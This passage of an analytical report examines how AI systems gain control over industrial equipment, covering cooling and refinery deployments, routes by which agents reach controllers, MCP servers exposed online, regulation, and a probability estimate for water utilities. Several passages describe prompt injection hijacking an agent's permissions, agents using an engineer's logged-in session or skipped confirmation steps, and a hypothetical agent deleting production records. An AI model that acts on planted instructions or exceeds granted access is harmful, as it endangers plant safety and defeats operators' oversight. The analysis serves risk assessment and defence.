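Nuclear plants come first because their approved plans specified a physical arrangement that an inspector could check by looking for a receiver at the plant's end of the fibre. It is unclear how much of the isolation the plants would have chosen without regulation.

The best-supported effect of the electricity standards is redirection. Anderson and Fuloria, NERC and Alrich independently describe companies responding to the wording of a rule by changing the type of link or the boundaries of a system. But none of them measured how common this was, and the firewalls at 89% of the companies in NERC's study may well have improved security more than the avoidance weakened it. There is very little evidence of reversal, given that two thirds of the sites remained connected.

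NIS2 ranks above the pipeline directives only because a fall in connections has been measured, though that fall is open to debate. The pipeline directives affect network design more directly and apply to far fewer owners, so they may have achieved more, but TSA has not published the results.

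## What access AI systems have to physical equipment now

Some owners already let AI systems move valves and run cooling equipment without a person approving each action. In the documented cases, engineers trained each system for one process and allowed it to change only certain settings. AI agents built on language models have much less formal access, and mostly read data and give advice. But an agent can reach a controller by routes that nobody approved for it, such as an engineer's logged-in laptop.

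### Narrow systems in closed-loop control

The usual method of automatic control is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which sets a valve according to the error e, the gap between a target and the latest measurement:

valve setting = A × e + B × (the running total of e) + C × (how fast e is changing)

An engineer picks the constants A, B and C and can work out what the controller will do with any series of readings. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to choose targets for the PID controllers. Both methods can work poorly when conditions change suddenly, such as when rain cools a distillation column, and an experienced operator then has to take over.

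Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes three ways to use AI to control equipment. The AI can suggest targets to an operator, enter the targets itself, or set the valves directly. In the last two, it has write access and acts without approval.

Google's system at first only recommended settings for its data centres. Google (2016) trained neural networks on readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect a data centre's energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation wouldn't push the data centre past its limits. In a test at a live data centre, following the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, the figure the MIRI essay cites.

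*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes new readings and predicts the effects of many possible actions. It discards the actions it has little confidence in and picks the most efficient of those that meet the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a second set of limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a limit, the equipment automatically goes to a neutral state. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and the ordinary programmed rules then take over.

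Direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months. The 30% is less than the 40% from the advisory test, though the two were measured differently. Google also kept the direct version within a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings.

Yokogawa's best-known project is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level in a distillation column steady while using as much waste heat as possible. An AI took over the job, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article that Yokogawa sponsored. The engineers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher score. The AI practised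 on a simulator, and the engineers trained it further if they couldn't explain its behaviour.

For the next six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022. Operators never took over during that time, and no product was substandard. The plant formally adopted the AI in March 2023 and has used it for more than four years. Fixed rules limit what the AI can do, and operators can switch it off. The plant also kept its alarms and its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.

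Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI system used 40% less steam than manual control. The comparison covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant is presumably much smaller.

Refineries have handed over more settings to AI. In January 2024, ENEOS, the parent group's oil company, put an AI in continuous control of a crude oil distillation unit at Kawasaki (ENEOS, 2024). The system monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves simultaneously. ENEOS had been developing such systems with the AI firm Preferred Networks since 2018. It says the AI is steadier and more efficient than manual operation, but gives no figure for the saving. According to *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page on ENEOS's website, a similar system is in regular use on a second unit.

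The American company Imubit says its software writes new targets minute by minute to a refinery's existing controllers, which move the valves, within limits that plant engineers set. At the Big West refinery, for example, the software could adjust two main settings on a column that separates light hydrocarbons, according to PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the company's count of more than 90 closed-loop applications and an added margin of $0.30 to $0.50 a barrel.

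At that rate, a refinery processing 100,000 barrels a day would gain about $11 million to $18 million a year before paying for the software. The engineers in Salmon, Idaho, expected their remote-control system to save $11,600 a year. The saving S in the decision rule is therefore roughly a thousand times larger for the refinery, which helps explain why so many of these projects are at refineries and so few are at small waterworks.

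At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several Yokogawa AIs together control the unit that removes acid gases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that early results included 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. Yokogawa calls these systems agents, an ordinary term in reinforcement learning, but they don't pursue varied tasks by calling tools.

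The clearest grid example is in Switzerland, where the national grid operator, Swissgrid, corrects imbalances between generation and consumption with control energy, meaning extra output or reductions that suppliers have offered at short notice. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, describes a tool that once advised operators which offers to use and now activates them automatically. Power stations change their output because of its choices, though it doesn't open circuit breakers. Swissgrid credits it with saving tens of millions of francs. Swissgrid (2026) reports 22% fewer activations of one type of control energy in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, and attributes only part of the drop to the AI.

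| Deployment | What the AI sets | Limits and fallback | Reported benefit | Move from advice to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | Two sets of safety limits; programmed rules take over | About 30% better cooling efficiency | Just over a year |
| ENEOS Materials | Two valves | Fixed rules and interlocks; return to conventional control | About 40% less steam than manual control | Six months of advice |
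| ENEOS crude unit | 13 valves | Not described | Steadier and more efficient, no figure | Not described |
| Imubit's refineries | Targets for existing controllers | Engineers' limits; operators can switch it off | $0.30 to $0.50 a barrel | Not described |
| Fadhili gas plant | Acid gas removal | The plant's existing safety functions | 10% to 15% less steam and amine | Three phases, length not given |
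| Swissgrid | Which offers of control energy to activate | Operators regularly check the results | Tens of millions of francs | Switched over between January and May 2025 |

The interval between Google's advisory and direct versions is an estimate. Google announced the advisory version in July 2016, and Gamble and Gao's graph of the direct version begins in September 2017.

Every figure in the table comes from a company that owns or sells the system. Companies rarely publicise projects they abandon, so these cases show that closed-loop AI control is possible and sometimes profitable, but they don't show how often owners who try it keep using it.

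### Why owners stopped requiring approval

Approving each action takes work. Google's operators told the developers that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether they could get the savings without carrying them out by hand. At Swissgrid, the advisory tool took so much time that staff hardly used it, and some asked why a machine should do better than people with decades of experience. The company brought in interns to help run the tool and later automated the whole step.

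ENEOS Materials, by contrast, treated the six months of human review as a test the AI had to pass. All three owners eventually stopped requiring approval, which fits the Knight essay's view that human approval of every action rarely lasts. They did so only after a period of good results, and each let the AI act on a particular task with people still watching. These cases don't show that an owner would let the same AI shut down a plant or override an interlock.

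Other grid projects have stayed further from live control. VDE (2026) describes GridCompanion, a German assistant that helps control-room staff with analysis but doesn't intervene in the grid. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* reports tests of an AI voltage controller on real inverters and batteries connected to a simulated grid.

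Letting an AI act without operators' approval also makes manual control a weaker fallback over time. Before the AI took over at Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the two valves themselves dozens of times a day. If they switched it off now, some of them might be adjusting the valves for the first time in years. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and that problems with an AI in active control can escalate before operators notice them.

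AI can control equipment without a connection to an outside network. GridCompanion runs entirely on the grid operator's own computers, and Yokogawa sells its AI for controllers inside the plant. But Google's cooling system depends on constant communication with the cloud, and CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. In a Cisco survey described by RCR Wireless (2026), 97% of industrial leaders expected AI to significantly increase their need for connectivity. Cisco sells networking equipment, so it has an interest in that answer, but AI still seems likely to give owners another reason to add network connections.

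### How an AI agent reaches a controller

A language model produces text, and an agent is a model whose surrounding software treats some of that text as requests to use a tool. The agent can do whatever its tools can do, so its access to a pump, for example, depends on what somebody has connected it to. There are three main routes by which agents get access to physical equipment.

#### An engineer's logged-in workstation

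Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* points out that if an engineer is logged in to a SCADA screen or a supplier's remote-access portal, an agent on the same computer may be able to use it too, even if nobody has installed AI in the plant. An agent that can see the screen and move the mouse can click on a pump in the HMI as an operator would, and the PLC receives the same message.

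The article describes a hypothetical engineer who asks an agent to make a laptop run faster. The agent deletes some large files that nobody has opened for a while, and they turn out to be production records on a shared plant drive. The engineer had permission to delete them, so no security system intervenes. The same thing could happen with a controller's settings.

#### A supplier's assistant

Suppliers are adding language models to the software that operators already use. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs analysis tools in an electricity company's control room and briefs the operators on the results. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) reports that the California grid operator is testing a language model to help coordinate planned maintenance. Both products help people make decisions, but people still do the switching.

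An assistant's access depends on which functions the supplier connects to it. A supplier could start with an assistant that only writes reports, then release an update that lets it change settings, and a small owner might not notice. CISA therefore advises owners to get contracts that spell out what the AI features do, and to keep the ability to turn them off.

#### An MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is an open standard that lets AI systems find and use outside tools and data. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that lists tools and describes each one. The agent's software passes the list to the model. When the model calls a tool, the server runs it and returns the result.

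Suppose a developer at a water works writes a server with two tools, one that reads a tank's level and one that starts pump P-101. If someone tells a model connected to the server to keep the tank full, it can check the level with the first tool and, if the level is low, start the pump with the second. The server translates the second call into a Modbus message and sends it to the PLC. This works even if the model has no information about Modbus, and nothing in the message shows the PLC that a model made the request.

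The developer could limit the agent to read access by leaving out the second tool. The agent's software may also ask a person to confirm each call, but many such programs let the user turn off this confirmation step, which lets the agent act without approval. Diagrams of the plant's network don't show this setting.

### Formal deployment and unsanctioned use

Surveys differ widely on how far AI has entered industry, mainly because they ask different questions. Cisco surveyed more than 1,000 people in 19 countries who make decisions about operational technology. RCR Wireless reports that 61% of the organisations in the survey were using AI in live operations, and that 20% considered their deployments mature. "AI in live operations" is a broad category that could include both software that inspects products for scratches and software that controls a furnace.

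Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning to use AI for security tasks, such as spotting intruders, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions. Estimates of industrial AI adoption can therefore be 8%, 61% or 88%, depending on the question, and none of these figures measures how many systems can change a setting on a controller.

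The best available description of agents is *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), by two engineers at ACS, a company that designs and builds industrial facilities. It reports that most industrial deployments only monitor equipment and notify people. For instance, an agent might notice that a machine's failures depend on how many cycles it has run, not on how many months have passed, and recommend a new maintenance schedule. An operator then looks at the evidence and decides. These agents have read access and give advice, which is the stage Google's cooling system had reached in 2016.

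Krans and Idzikowski also say that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules from their employers. Manufacturing Business Technology calls the resulting connections "shadow AI access". Neither article gives a figure, and a survey of managers would be a poor way to get one, since they can't report connections they don't know about. Companies without a central list of remote access points would also have trouble finding an agent that used one of those points.

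Unsanctioned agents may be less common than official ones, but each could have far wider access. The AI at Yokkaichi can move two valves, within limits that engineers tested for months. An agent on the laptop of an engineer who maintains a whole plant might be able to reach every PLC in it, limited only by the engineer's permissions and the plant's interlocks. A base rate that counted only official deployments would miss these cases.

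### MCP servers on the public internet

Some MCP servers are exposed to the whole internet. A scan reported in Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 of them at 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026. The scanner queried each server for what it offered, and 11,379 listed at least one tool.

Censys sorted the services by keywords in their tools' names. It put 687, or about 5.5%, in a category called "system control", which covers control of a computer, such as running commands or stopping programs, and is not specific to industrial control systems. About 90 services had tools with names like "run_command". Another 74, or 0.6%, offered to monitor or control smart-home equipment and other connected devices.

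These numbers are weak evidence about access to machinery. Censys never called any of the tools, so it didn't establish that a stranger could control anything. MCP doesn't require a login by default, but a server may show its list of tools to anyone and still require a password to run them. Some of the servers may also be decoys. Censys thought one server that appeared to contain a company's passwords for its production systems was probably fake.

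Most of the servers also appear to have no connection to industry. The largest group offered access to databases and documents, and 22% of all the services were on Amazon's networks, where real controllers are rare.

A few of the "system control" servers matter more for industry than the 74 device servers do. One type lets an AI take screenshots of a Windows computer, move its mouse and type on its keyboard. Another server, apparently on someone's personal laptop, gave full access to the command line. If an engineer ran such a server on a workstation with network access to a plant, a stranger might be able to use it to operate the plant's HMI. Nobody has reported such a case from this scan, but a search for industrial tool names would miss one.

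Thousands of MCP servers were already on the open internet at the time of the scan, when MCP was less than 18 months old. Developers are generally supposed to run these servers on their own computers or inside a trusted network, as engineers once ran Modbus on private cables. The standard has since added optional support for logins. By 6 May, Censys had more than 21,000 servers in its data, but it had been scanning for less than two weeks, and some of the increase must come from finding servers that already existed.

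AI tools in general show the same pattern. Censys (2026) counted more than 294,000 addresses exposing AI software, up about 60% from about 183,000 nine months earlier, in October 2025. The number of exposed control systems, by contrast, has hardly changed since 2024. People who install AI software evidently still connect things to the internet faster than they secure them, even though the risks have long been common knowledge. But these people are mostly software developers, and a developer's willingness to expose a test database doesn't necessarily predict what the operator of a chlorine pump will do.

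### Guidance and law on AI in control systems

CISA's joint guidance describes predictive machine learning as typical of levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model, near the equipment. It places language models in the business networks at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant. Yokogawa's AI roughly fits this scheme, but a language model that can start a pump does not fit it.

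CISA asks owners to test an AI away from live equipment before using it in the plant, and to set in advance the level of poor performance at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. It also asks that any new connection for the AI pass through the plant's existing gateway. ENEOS Materials had taken several of these precautions years earlier, including the testing and the fallback. Its AI acts without human approval of each action, which CISA advises owners to limit but doesn't rule out.

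Another recommendation is that logs should record an AI under its own identity, separate from any human user, to help investigators tell whether an engineer or an agent changed a setting. This works only if the agent has its own account. An agent that an engineer installed privately will appear in the logs as the engineer.

This guidance is all voluntary. CISA also says that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. A cautious owner may find that nobody can certify an AI product, which could slow adoption at least as much as the guidance does.

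The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, keep technical records, and design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it. The company using the system has to assign competent people to oversee it. These rules don't require a person to approve each action, so a system like Google's, with a human override and automatic limits, could probably comply.

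Much depends on what counts as a safety component, and the Act's wording, like that of the electricity standards, leaves room for argument. The definition covers parts that perform a safety function and parts whose failure would endanger people or property. An AI that monitors for dangerous water pressure clearly qualifies. An AI that only saves electricity at a pumping station is harder to classify, because its purpose is economic but a bad enough mistake could burst a pipe. The Act's list of infrastructure doesn't include refineries and chemical plants, though rules on machinery may cover some of their equipment.

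The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the supporting technical standards were late. A system in use before the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A postponement would therefore give companies more time to install systems that the rules might never cover.

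### Access that attackers take

Attackers have also used AI against control systems whose owners never agreed to give AI access. In August 2026, the FBI and four other American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated software against Siemens PLCs in the United States. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a summary for water utilities, says that the agencies consider the threat active and that attackers are also targeting other makes of PLC.

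Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that the agencies think the attackers were mainly studying the equipment and preparing for later disruption. People chose the targets and used AI to help write their tools, which is quite different from an AI agent operating a plant by itself. Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, told the magazine that AI makes such attacks easier but that the remedy is still to stop giving attackers a path to the controller.

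These attacks shouldn't count towards a base rate for how readily owners grant access, since the owners didn't give the AI access. But they do affect the decision rule, because they raise p, the yearly chance of a damaging attack, for anyone whose equipment is exposed. An owner who connected a pump in 2015 was partly protected because few people knew how to attack one, and AI is weakening that protection.

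Attackers can also take over access that an owner did grant. CISA lists prompt injection among the risks of AI in industrial systems. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email from a supplier, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker can then use whatever permissions the owner gave the agent. This may only expose tank levels, but if the agent can start pumps, the plant has to rely on limits outside the AI, such as an interlock that stops a pump when the tank is full.

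## Estimating how readily AI agents will be given access

Predictions that AI agents will "get access to infrastructure" are hard to score, because almost any outcome would fit some version of them. A narrower question is easier to get wrong:

*In what share of mid-sized US drinking water utilities will an AI agent, at the end of 2030, be able to change a setting on working equipment without a person approving each action?*

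"Mid-sized" here means serving 50,000 to 99,999 people, which is EPA's range for a medium water system. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Concerns Related to Drinking Water Systems* (2024) covers 1,062 systems serving 50,000 people or more, and *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of large utilities, counts 493 serving at least 100,000. The difference gives roughly 570 mid-sized systems, which is approximate because the two counts come from different years.

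In this section, "agent" means an AI agent built on a language model, which excludes fixed programs and single-process AIs like the one that sets two valves at Yokkaichi. A "setting" is anything on a controller that affects an actuator, such as a pump's start command or a chlorine target. An agent has access if it can change a setting, even if it never does. Access counts if an employee or supplier gave it, whether or not the managers knew, but not if an attacker took it.

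Nobody collects the data that would settle this. Even so, writing the question down shows which parts of the answer have evidence behind them.

### The chain of probabilities

The share is a product of four conditional probabilities:

P(path) × P(agent | path) × P(write access | agent) × P(no approval | write access)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, the last term is the share of utilities that let an agent act alone, among those where an agent can already change a setting. The ranges below are illustrative judgements.

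| Step | Range | Does the control-system record inform it? |
|---|---|---|
| A network path reaches a controller | 0.95 to 1 | Yes, strongly |
| Somebody places an agent on that path | 0.5 to 0.9 | Very little |
| The agent has write access | 0.2 to 0.6 | Partly |
| Nobody approves each action | 0.3 to 0.7 | Very little |

Multiplying the low ends, and then the high ends, gives

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03

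1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38

or about 3% to 38% of utilities. The midpoints give about 14%.

The path is the one step to which several decades of evidence apply directly. According to a figure cited in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, 93% of North American water utilities have a SCADA system. A utility serving 50,000 people would be unusual without one. McGurk's assessments would put the isolated share below 0.6% if his sample were fair, but it probably wasn't. The exact share matters little here, because even if one utility in five were truly isolated, the central estimate would only drop from 14% to about 11%.

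**Placing an agent.** The agent can be on any computer with a route to a controller, including an office machine behind a firewall, so this condition is easy to meet. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* reports answers from 49 large utilities, collected before ChatGPT's release. Twelve had used some form of AI, though none had a full-scale, continuing application. Another 25 planned to use it within five years or thought they might. Together these make up 76%, which is inside the range, but "may plan to" is a weak commitment, and the AI was mostly software for predicting leaks and demand. Only 13% of the utilities contacted gave answers, and some of the others wrote back that they didn't know how to answer.

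Newer surveys show slow progress. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) describes AI adoption as almost nonexistent among the 100 professionals surveyed. The engineering firm Black & Veatch surveyed more than 600 people in the American water sector in 2026, and respondents rated their expertise in data science and AI at 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 5. But even at a utility with no such expertise, an engineer can install an agent on a laptop. The high end of the range depends mostly on such cases.

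**Write access.** Past decisions about remote access for people are somewhat useful here, because owners faced a similar choice. Of the water-system control screens that Censys found open to anyone online in 2024, about 13% allowed control and the rest only viewing. This is a loose guide, because those owners all used one product and hadn't meant to let strangers in. Owners usually gave staff and suppliers more than viewing rights, because they had set up the connection for remote repair.

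Official advice favours read-only access, but suppliers may encourage more than that. CISA tells owners to expect devices with built-in AI "for engineering and modifying control". Krans and Idzikowski write that advanced software can move beyond passive monitoring towards "agentic control", in which it may start corrective actions itself.

The best figures on how often people let AI agents act without approval come from programming. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, reposted the results. New users let the agent take every action without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly replaced approval with monitoring. Monitoring is harder when an agent is running a pumping station overnight.

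The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers the same study. That concentration in software is a reason for caution in applying the study's numbers to water systems, since a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. But Google, ENEOS Materials and Swissgrid all stopped requiring human approval for narrow AIs that run real equipment, so the risk of physical consequences alone isn't enough to make companies keep that requirement.

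Suppliers already let customers configure which decisions need human approval. Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* describes a system from Xylem Vue, a supplier of water software, in which the critical decisions that need human validation are defined in advance. Other decisions presumably go ahead without it.

### How far to trust the product

Even if everybody agreed that every utility has a network path, the range would still run from 3% to 38%. Nearly all of the uncertainty is in the other three steps, and most of it is in write access and approval. The history of control systems provides evidence for the network path, which is the easiest step, but little for the others, so it doesn't prove that AI agents will soon be running water works.

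The ends of the range are also unlikely, since they require all four steps to come out low or all four to come out high. If the steps' probabilities were unrelated and each value within their ranges were equally likely, the product would fall between about 6% and 24% nine times in ten. But they are probably related, which would make the extremes more likely than this calculation suggests. A run of reliable models would make owners more willing to install agents, give them write access and stop checking them, while a fatal accident would have the opposite effect.

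Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can give an estimate that is too low, an error Yudkowsky has called the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about a 2% chance of a nomination that Trump went on to win. Such an estimate can go wrong when the later odds aren't conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, and a utility that has given an agent write access is probably more relaxed about AI than the average utility. The ranges for write access and approval should therefore describe the more adventurous utilities that reach those steps, because ranges based on a typical cautious operator would be too low.

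The chain also assumes only one route. A supplier could install an agent inside the control network, on a computer with no outside link, and then the path would hardly matter. Including this possibility would raise the total a little.

Much of the remaining spread comes from how access is defined. If only officially approved agents count, an estimate near the low end is reasonable, because four years is a short time for a utility to choose a product, test it and hand over control. The upper half of the range becomes plausible if the definition also covers an engineer who leaves an agent running on a laptop that can program the plant's PLCs.

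### One utility or a thousand

A low share per utility still makes it very likely that some utility somewhere will do it. If each of n sites has a chance p, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Inspector General's report includes 1,062 systems, so 1,000 is a realistic number for medium and large utilities combined. If p is 3%, the low estimate, the expected number that give an agent this access is 30, and the chance that none does is 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion. Even if p is only 0.3%, the chance that at least one does is 95%.

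Independence is a strong assumption, because utilities buy from the same suppliers, hire the same integrators and answer to the same state officials. One software update could give an agent write access at hundreds of sites in a week, and a letter from a regulator could remove it. The average chance per site is always about 3% in these invented scenarios, so correlation leaves the expected number at 30 but changes how the cases are likely to be spread.

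| Scenario | At least one of 1,000 | At least 100 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites decide independently | Nearly certain | Almost impossible |
| 10% chance that agents catch on (29% of sites); otherwise 0.1% of sites | 67% | 10% |
| 10% chance that agents catch on (30% of sites); otherwise none | 10% | 10% |
| Every site does it or none does | 3% | 3% |

The last two rows assume that fewer than one utility in a thousand gives an agent access in the worlds where agents don't become widely used. That is hard to believe, because a single careless engineer with a laptop is enough to count, so the second row is the most realistic of the three with correlation. It is therefore safe to predict that at least one utility will grant access, but this is weak evidence of how readily owners in general do so, since the prediction holds even if 99 in 100 refuse.

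Which figure matters depends on the argument. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It says that smaller organisations tend to connect new AIs to every tool they can as soon as they can, and a few cases are enough to support that point. Only a large share would support the claim that society will come to depend on AI-run infrastructure. For public safety, the third column is the most worrying, because a hundred utilities with the same agent can make the same mistake on the same day. CISA lists cascading failure from more tightly coupled actions among the risks of unreliable AI.

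Most American water systems are also much smaller than the ones in the question. EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024) counts 49,738 systems that serve residents year-round. Of these, 91% serve 10,000 people or fewer, and just over half serve no more than 500. A village with one well may never install an agent, or may use whichever one its supplier includes. Multiplying the estimate by 50,000 would therefore be a mistake, though the larger systems serve 79% of the population.

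### Is the comparison with control systems fair?

The chain bases its path estimate on indirect links inside plants, which McGurk found at critical infrastructure sites, and not on counts of exposed devices. There is a good objection to using those counts as a base rate, since most exposed devices are minor, and an owner who leaves a cinema's heating online hasn't shown any willingness to do the same with a chlorine pump.

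Important utilities also have security weaknesses that outsiders can see. Using a passive scan, the EPA Office of Inspector General found serious weaknesses in 97 of the 1,062 drinking water systems it scanned. Those 97 served about 26.6 million people, or roughly 274,000 each, compared with an average of about 182,000 across all the systems scanned. The difference may arise because larger utilities have more equipment to scan. The weaknesses may also be in office systems, so the scan doesn't show that anyone could reach a pump. The objection does hold for the most dangerous actuators. The question covers any setting, so an estimate for chlorine dosing alone should be much lower.

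#### Connecting a pump is different from handing it over

An operator using a remote link from home still makes the decisions, whereas an agent that acts without approval makes them itself. An owner could accept remote links for 30 years and never consider such an agent. This objection to using remote access as a base rate is mostly right, which is why the chain treats having a network path and being allowed to act without approval as separate steps.

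Water utilities let automated systems make operating decisions long ago, under rules that show what safeguards regulators want. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), written by officials from ten states and Ontario, sets conditions for running a surface-water treatment plant with nobody on site. The utility has to identify every critical function and monitor it automatically. The plant must shut itself down on any major alarm, and it may not restart itself afterwards. A certified operator checks the site at least once a day and is otherwise on call. Before running the plant unattended, the utility plans a demonstration of at least six months, with a certified operator on duty, to test each critical component.

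These standards require that the operator on call be able to run the plant remotely, so a utility that wants to leave its plant unstaffed needs a network path. This requirement, which officials set as a condition for safe automation, helps explain why the path estimate is so high.

An agent could in principle go through the same demonstration, but its supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year, whereas a fixed program continues to behave as it did during the test. If each new model needed another six months of testing, the agent would be under test most of the time. Regulators could instead approve the limits around the agent, such as the automatic shutdown, and let the model change within them. ENEOS Materials and Google rely on external limits of this kind. Whether state officials would accept this for drinking water is a matter of judgement, because the history of modems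 provides no evidence on the question.

Advising is also closer to controlling than the objection assumes. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical AI that may speak only to one person, Alice, who carries out its plans for new technology. Because she can't fully understand the steps, the AI in effect acts through her. Advice about a tank level is far simpler than a superintelligence's inventions, and any operator can check it. But an operator who follows a schedule covering 40 pumps and tomorrow's electricity prices may find it nearly as hard to verify as Alice finds the AI's plans.

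#### AI needs no new wiring

Control systems took decades to connect, partly because someone had to visit each site to install a modem. An AI agent is software and can use existing connections and logins. MIRI adds that AI makes it easier to change systems, since it can do the tedious work of converting old data and rebuilding software around a new product. On this view, the control-system record understates how quickly agents will be given access, and the estimate for 2030 should be raised.

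This applies well to unsanctioned agents, which spread as fast as people can download them. For official agents, a lack of wiring doesn't seem to be what holds utilities back. The utilities Black & Veatch surveyed have had the cables and sensors for years. It found that 70% of respondents collect enough data but only 19% use it effectively. Among those with a digital strategy who had not achieved most of their goals, 71% blamed a shortage of staff.

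But some of the older barriers may not apply to agents. The large utilities surveyed before ChatGPT's release worried about finding specialists, gathering "a mountain of data" to train a model, and paying programmers more than water professionals. A general-purpose agent is already trained and can write its own code. If staffing is the main constraint, an agent that does some of the work may appeal more to a short-staffed utility than to a well-staffed one, as remote monitoring did.

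#### Errors and blame

A utility would be at fault for its agent's mistakes in a way that it isn't for an attack. CISA warns that AI can give operators fabricated data, that a model becomes less accurate as a process changes, and that engineers may be unable to work out why it acted as it did. Agents also respond too slowly for some jobs, but not for adjusting the many settings that operators change only every few minutes or hours.

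Small error rates add up when nobody checks an agent's actions. Suppose an agent at a water utility takes 100 actions a day and one in 10,000 is a serious mistake (both figures are invented). Over the 36,500 actions it takes in a year, the utility should expect between three and four serious mistakes, though interlocks would stop some of them. An office could tolerate that rate, but a water manager probably could not, because the manager would have to explain any boil-water notice that resulted.

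Liability already seems to make operators cautious. One respondent in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* wrote that a water system "should never be 'set on automatic'", and several wanted to leave critical decisions to people. The researchers suggest giving AI data-heavy, low-risk tasks first, and think utilities might extend its use as they gain confidence. Liability therefore probably delays AI access to dangerous settings much more than to minor ones. This is the best reason to keep the write-access range well below the placement range, and it might justify an even lower figure for 2030.

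It does much less to restrain the engineer with the laptop, who isn't thinking about liability at all.

#### AI as a defender

Owners could use AI to find the forgotten modems that scanners and consultants miss, and disconnect some of them. If that worked well, exposed equipment might have a shorter half-life than the seven years for Rockwell controllers. This would change the estimate very little, because an owner who finds a modem usually puts a login or gateway in front of it, which leaves the network path in place.

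Defending infrastructure can also require giving AI network access to it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, describes a research agent trained on 14 days of a control network's traffic. It uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live process. It isn't a language model, so it would not count here, but its design shows that defensive AI is heading towards direct control of physical processes. An intruder may need only minutes, so a defender that waits for someone to approve each response may be too late.

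Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports new research indicating that attackers are improving and warns that operators are running out of time. Faster attacks give owners reason both to disconnect their systems and to automate their response. The record of the past ten years suggests that few will disconnect, so the need for defence may, on balance, raise the chance that an agent acts alone.

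### Other reference classes

Control systems are one possible comparison. People have also had to decide whether to let software fly aircraft, launch nuclear weapons, trade shares and drive cars, and the results differ greatly.

Airlines have given automated systems extensive control over flight. A British airliner made the first automatic landing with paying passengers in 1965, and since 1988 the Airbus A320's computers have refused pilot commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Regulators allowed this by certifying software whose behavior is fixed to a strict standard, under which a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Certification still failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people, and American regulators grounded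 the aircraft for 20 months. Airlines then returned it to service with corrected software and kept their automation.

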